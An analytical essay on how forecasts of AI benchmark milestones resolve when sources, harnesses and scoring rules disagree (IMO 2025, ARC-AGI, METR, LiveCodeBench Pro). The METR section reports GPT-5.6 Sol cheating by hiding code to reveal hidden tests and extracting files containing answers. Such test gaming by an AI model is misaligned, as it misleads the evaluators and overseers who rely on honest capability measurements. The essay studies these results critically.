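Two AI safety researchers had estimated the chance that an AI would win gold by then. In the 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano's estimate was 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. A gold medal would therefore double the weight of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, while a failure would increase the relative weight of Christiano's view by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

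The IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition, required the AI to be open source before the first day of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast false even if the capability existed, and he forecast only that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's version required that an AI built before the IMO be able to win gold in it.

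Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a market on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, traders argued about how it should resolve if OpenAI's o3 won gold on 2024 problems it had not seen. One thought this would settle the bet in spirit, and another objected that o3 was built after the 2024 contest. Christiano ended the argument by commenting that he would judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree. Without his comment, a council would have had to guess what the two men had meant.

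On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, for exactly 35 points. The model had worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. OpenAI hadn't taken part in the official grading, and had asked three former medallists to grade each proof separately and then agree on a score. Two days later, Google announced a result that the Olympiad's coordinators had graded. Its model had solved the same five problems and received the same score (Willison, 2025).

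Either model would have missed gold if it had lost a single point. If official graders had a 2% chance of finding a flaw in each of the five proofs that OpenAI's graders accepted, the chance of OpenAI's model losing the medal would be $1-0.98^5$, or about 10%. Google's official result removes this doubt for a question about whether any AI won gold, but not for a question about OpenAI.

More broadly, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students who might not reliably win even bronze could reach gold if their team leader gave them several days, let them work together, or submitted only the best of their six solutions. The leader could also silently withdraw the team after a bad result. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest. Silent withdrawals may matter most to forecasters, because they make a published success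 the best of an unknown number of attempts.

The difficulty of the problems also varies from year to year. Before the contest, Epoch AI warned that even a gold medal for AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for formal proofs, might reveal nothing new if none of the problems required much creativity. The successful systems were general language models, which makes the result more informative. But by one difficulty rating, the contest was the first Olympiad in 20 years with five fairly easy problems.

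The Manifold market's price was 45% on 12 July. Manifold resolved it on 9 December, presumably as yes, since Google's result met Christiano's test. Other markets on almost the same event had different rules.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* required the AI to keep to the contestants' time limits, without internet access or advance access to the problems. Reliable publications also had to report the result within a month. Both companies' results seem to qualify.

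Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved as no on 29 July, because public models had scored far below gold in an independent test by MathArena. A trader cited a paper that reported a much better result from an older model. The question's author rejected it because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled a solution 20 times. The author argued that once solutions are online, people who write prompts can leak them to a model without quite meaning to.

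Google had also put general hints into its model's instructions, but presumably before anyone at the company had seen the problems. A rule against hints would have excluded both results. Requiring the prompt to exist before the problems are public would probably have excluded only the other result, and that requirement is easier to check.

Some real-money markets tied the answer to particular organisations. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds another prize for AI mathematics. A Polymarket question with about $1 million in trading required an AI to win either the Grand Challenge or the XTX prize, which neither OpenAI nor Google had done. Some of the last buyers paid a tenth of a cent for a yes share, although Google had announced an official gold-medal score in July.

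The contract had the same weakness as the contract on the North Korean missile launch. Some traders had noticed the problem in advance. One pointed out on Manifold that the real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI.

Lagerros and Goldhaber's three-route condition would have handled the Olympiad well. Under the report route, the question would have resolved yes on 19 July if a company's own graders are credible and on 21 July if they aren't, so the dispute over grading moves the date by only two days. The counterfactual route would not have resolved it yes before the contest, because forecasters were split about evenly and the threshold is 95%. The equivalence route would have needed a result like Google's from 2024, which a council would probably not have judged as impressive as gold, because the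 systems scored 28 points and took longer than contestants are allowed.

### Who may report an ARC-AGI-2 score

The Olympiad publishes its problems after the contest, so anyone can check a proof. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize, are harder to check because the organisation keeps some of the test sets hidden. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule, which the test taker has to discover, and that nobody should be able to prepare for any of them. The test taker has two attempts at each answer, so a system that is right 80% of the time on each attempt, independently, would score 96%.

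One Metaculus question is "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?" ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5% in July 2026. In September, OpenAI included a score of 95.0% in the results table it published with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The provisional answer is 92.5 if only verified scores count, or 95.0 if a developer's own figure is enough.

The question was still open on 26 October 2026. The median of its 755 forecasters was 96.5, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 94.4 to 98.3. That range includes 95.0 but not 92.5, so forecasters seem to expect either a higher verified score in the last two months of the year or a ruling that accepts developers' figures. In March, when the copy in Longterm Wiki showed 724 forecasters, the median was 91.4.

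The two scores differ by about three puzzles on a test of 120. For a system with a true accuracy of 95%, the standard deviation from chance alone is about two percentage points. Equally good systems could easily produce both scores, yet the answer to the question depends on which source is used.

A third possible source is the public set of puzzles, which anyone can run. On a Manifold question about whether any AI model would score above 90%, a trader linked to a start-up's claim of 97.9% on the public set, which is higher than Metaculus' median for the whole year. The trader didn't treat the claim as settling the question and was waiting for a run on the private set. At about the same time, a new version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think raised the best score for a major developer's system from 54% to 84.6%.

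Traders also disagreed about whether the start-up's software should count, because its developers had built it specifically for ARC-AGI. One trader distinguished it from general coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, though he said he might be wrong about the difference. The distinction is reasonable if the question is about general ability, but applying it requires judging what the developers intended, and most large developers also work on improving their ARC-AGI scores.

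A question is easier to resolve when it names a single source. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) asked for the winning score in ARC Prize's 2025 contest. It specified one column of one leaderboard and excluded disqualified entries. When it closed in November 2025, forecasters favoured a score between 20% and 30%, and *ARC Prize 2025* puts the best contest entry at 24%. That answer was clear, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know how well AI could solve these puzzles, because commercial systems outside the contest had reached 54% by early 2026.

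Suppose the three routes were applied to a threshold of 94%. The result of the report route depends on whether "credible" includes a developer's own table. Lagerros and Goldhaber's wording doesn't exclude this, so the most natural reading is that it does. A stricter council could instead use the counterfactual route and ask whether a competent laboratory could get 94% in a verified test.

The 95.0% score alone wouldn't convince such a council, because a system with a true accuracy of 95% has only about a 75% chance of solving at least 113 of 120 new puzzles. But a laboratory could also improve its system, and the record had climbed from 54% to over 90% within months, so a council could reasonably be 95% confident. The equivalence route adds little, because the obvious equivalent result is the 97.9% on public puzzles, where the developers could check their work against the answers.

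### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A forecasting question that requires a verified score is still ambiguous if the verifier publishes two. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal, then reach the goal, and loses points for using more actions than people typically need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

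With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the game record when it gets too long (called compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses on the same set of hidden games.

OpenAI had asked for something like the second harness in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, from a shrinking record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about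 a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness because giving every developer's model the same minimal interface allows a like-for-like comparison, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize considers both results worth knowing and will report both from now on.

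The argument from comparison is sound, although the same interface can suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so removing it may lower their scores more than those of a model trained without it. The argument about AGI is a weaker reason to ignore the higher score. People who play the games remember what they were thinking, so letting a model do the same seems fair. Letting it write and run programs is less clearly fair. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that also allowed this, but treats the result separately because its human testers had no such tools.

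The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. Astra got 62.7% on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% on the adapter with high effort. With high effort on both, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. Across six settings, Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did worse with low effort than with none. With the adapter, it got at least 96.7% at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

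OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning that it had reached the top of the scale, and reported only the 99.9% score. That score is accurate for one of the harnesses, but people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its launch coverage. Of the apparent 92-point gain, 37 points come from changing the harness. The gain on the Standard harness alone is 55 points, which is still very large for a single generation of models.

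Scores near 100% had also appeared before Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with 100% on the public demonstration games, dated 29 July. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands Agents' harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Nobody seems to have independently verified this claim. A question that accepted any credible report of 90% on "ARC-AGI-3" could have resolved yes in July because of Tycho, about five weeks before Astra.

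Suppose instead that a question requires 90% on the hidden games but doesn't specify a harness. The report route returns yes because ARC Prize itself published the 99.9% score. If the question specifies the Standard harness, the report route returns no. The counterfactual route probably does too, because 62.7% is too far from 90% for a council to be 95% confident. The equivalence route would require the council to decide whether 99.9% with memory is as impressive as 90% without it. OpenAI and ARC Prize had the same disagreement over the harness, so a council with members from both sides would probably not reach the required confidence.

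Like the choice of harness, cost can affect how a question resolves. Astra's best run cost about $26,000 on the Standard harness and about $19,000 on the adapter. On an earlier Manifold question about reaching 85% on an ARC test, a trader argued for no because o3 had passed 85% but cost far more than the rules allowed. That market also excluded solutions that seemed heavily overfitted. A cost limit is much easier to apply than a rule about overfitting, but it makes the question partly about prices.

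### Three time horizons for one model

A tester can also get several answers from a single set of runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

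GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's estimate for the model depends on how it counts the runs that involved cheating.

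| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks. It cheats on seven, solves two of the others and fails one. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 67% if METR discards those runs. The model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

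Discarding the runs leaves very little evidence about the hardest tasks. METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. But it is a good rule for a milestone because developers can't benefit from a model's cheating unless the testers miss it and count it as success. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced a different estimate under the same rule.

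METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's result and below Claude Mythos's.

If a question asked whether METR will report a time horizon of at least 24 hours, one of the three estimates would give a no and two would give a yes. The report route should return no, because METR's usual method gives 11.3 hours. Someone who bet on yes could cite the upper end of the interval, 40 hours, but the lower end is five hours. It is also doubtful that an estimate the tester doesn't stand behind counts as a "credible report". Question writers should therefore name the tester's standard rule and specify how the question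 resolves if the tester publishes an estimate but calls it unreliable.

Both council routes would also have resolved to no. METR's overall judgement of the model, which is close to what a council would produce, did not support a figure far above the standard estimate. A council might have been less sure about a threshold of 12 hours, which is only slightly above the estimate, but it could not have reached the required 95% confidence with an interval of five to 40 hours.

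METR was not fully independent of OpenAI. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A forecasting question that requires "independent" confirmation should specify whether a test under such an agreement qualifies.

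### Five problems out of fifteen

Small tests cause trouble even if nobody disputes how to score them. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best accuracy any system would reach on its hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

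The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It adds that the 2026 question will resolve to at least 33%, even if systems do worse on later sets of problems. A reader pointed out in the comments that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five.

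If we treat those 15 as a random sample of similar problems, we can calculate an exact 95% confidence interval for the model's true accuracy. The lower end is the accuracy at which five or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the accuracy at which five or fewer would:

$$P(X\ge 5\mid p=0.118)\approx P(X\le 5\mid p=0.616)\approx 0.025,\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(15,p).$$

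The interval therefore runs from about 12% to 62%. It barely includes the experts' 14%, since a system with a true accuracy of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems (33%) about 5% of the time. If ten such systems each took their own random set of 15, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one solved five or more.

However, the experts were predicting the record score, which includes luck, so their median was too low whatever the model's true accuracy is. A forecaster who knew that the test had 15 problems should also have expected the score to move in steps of almost seven points, such as from 13% (two problems) to 20% (three). New sets of problems also appear over time, which gives systems several chances to set a record. A system with a true accuracy of 20% that attempted four sets of 15 problems would have about a 51% chance of reaching 33% on at least one.

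The same reader argued that progress was smaller than the score suggests, because the four best models when the survey opened had already solved three hard problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added only two. But each of those models had solved just one, while GPT-5.2 solved all five, a clearly better result than any of theirs. Compared with each of them, it gained four problems and lost none. With only four differences, the two-sided p-value is 12.5%, so this evidence of improvement is suggestive at most.

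The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence for its general conclusion. It cites its earlier finding that experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Those tests are much larger, so luck can't explain much of the error.

A yes-or-no version of the question might have asked whether any system would reach 30% in 2026. Under the report route, that question resolves yes because five problems were solved, and it would have resolved no with four. Under the counterfactual route, it would presumably have resolved no in December 2025, given that the median expert expected 14%. The equivalence route had no obvious candidate. A confirmation clause would have been easy to apply because the benchmark keeps adding problems, but the writer would have had to combine several sets, since a second set of 15 would be far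 too small to confirm anything.

### How one survey settled five benchmark questions

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people at the start of 2025 to forecast several numbers for the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Five of the questions were about benchmarks, and forecasters predicted the best score on each.

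| Benchmark | Median forecast | Resolution |
|---|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts mostly look good, but some of the answers were uncertain. The RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. If the model had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, its overall score would have fallen below the forecast of 1.1. Epoch AI also thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if somebody had tested them.

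The OSWorld answer was 66.3% when the review first appeared. An editor later raised it to 72.6%, which would have changed the resolution of a question about reaching 70% from no to yes. A July update also altered most of OSWorld's tasks, and about 10% of the tasks use live web data, so scores from January and December aren't strictly comparable.

For FrontierMath, forecasters started from OpenAI's reported score of about 25% for o3, but the final answer came from Epoch AI's own tests, where o3's best score was 18.7%. Someone who expected a gain of 15 points would have predicted 40%, but the same gain on Epoch's tests would give about 34%. The final score of 40.7% was two problems above 40% on the 290 private problems in the main set, and Epoch later found many of the problems to be faulty.

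These problems did little harm because the survey asked for numbers. Revising the OSWorld answer by six points changed the forecasters' errors by six points, but on a yes-or-no question the same revision could have turned a good forecast into a very bad one. Forecasters could also give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the answer, so forecasters had allowed for roughly the right amount of uncertainty.

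Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had kept the SWE-bench Verified score down, because analyses at the time estimated an error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more plausible, because a model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score 83.6%, below the forecast of 88%.

Forecasters also tried to predict what companies would disclose. Many expected low published scores on Cybench because a high score would attract scrutiny by suggesting that the model could help with cyberattacks. The result was 20 points above the median forecast, so they seem to have overestimated this effect, at least for 2025.

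The survey had less control over its four questions about whether OpenAI would move its models to a higher risk level for a given danger. The three on cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks resolved yes. The median forecaster had given the fourth, on persuasion, a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question had no answer. OpenAI had more power over these questions than a developer has over either of Metaculus' AGI questions, because its own classification was the outcome and it could also remove the category.

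### The five milestones compared

The table uses the thresholds from the examples above. The answers for the two council routes are estimates of what a careful council would have decided.

| Milestone | Competing results | Ruling by 26 October 2026 | Report route | Counterfactual route | Equivalence route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the 2025 Olympiad | 35 points from Google (official grading) and OpenAI (its own graders) | Manifold's main market presumably yes; its market on public models no | Yes | No before the contest | No |
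| 94% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 | 92.5% verified; 95.0% in OpenAI's table | Metaculus' question on the highest score still open | Yes if developers' figures count | Probably yes | Probably no |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on the Standard harness; 99.9% on the Provider Adapter | No question; ARC Prize reports both | Yes, unless the question requires the Standard harness | Probably no on the Standard harness | Probably no |
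| METR time horizon of 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No question; METR calls none of them robust | No under METR's standard rule | No | No |
| 30% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 33%, from 5 of 15 problems | Forecasting Research Institute expects an answer of at least 33% | Yes | No in December 2025 | No clear candidate |
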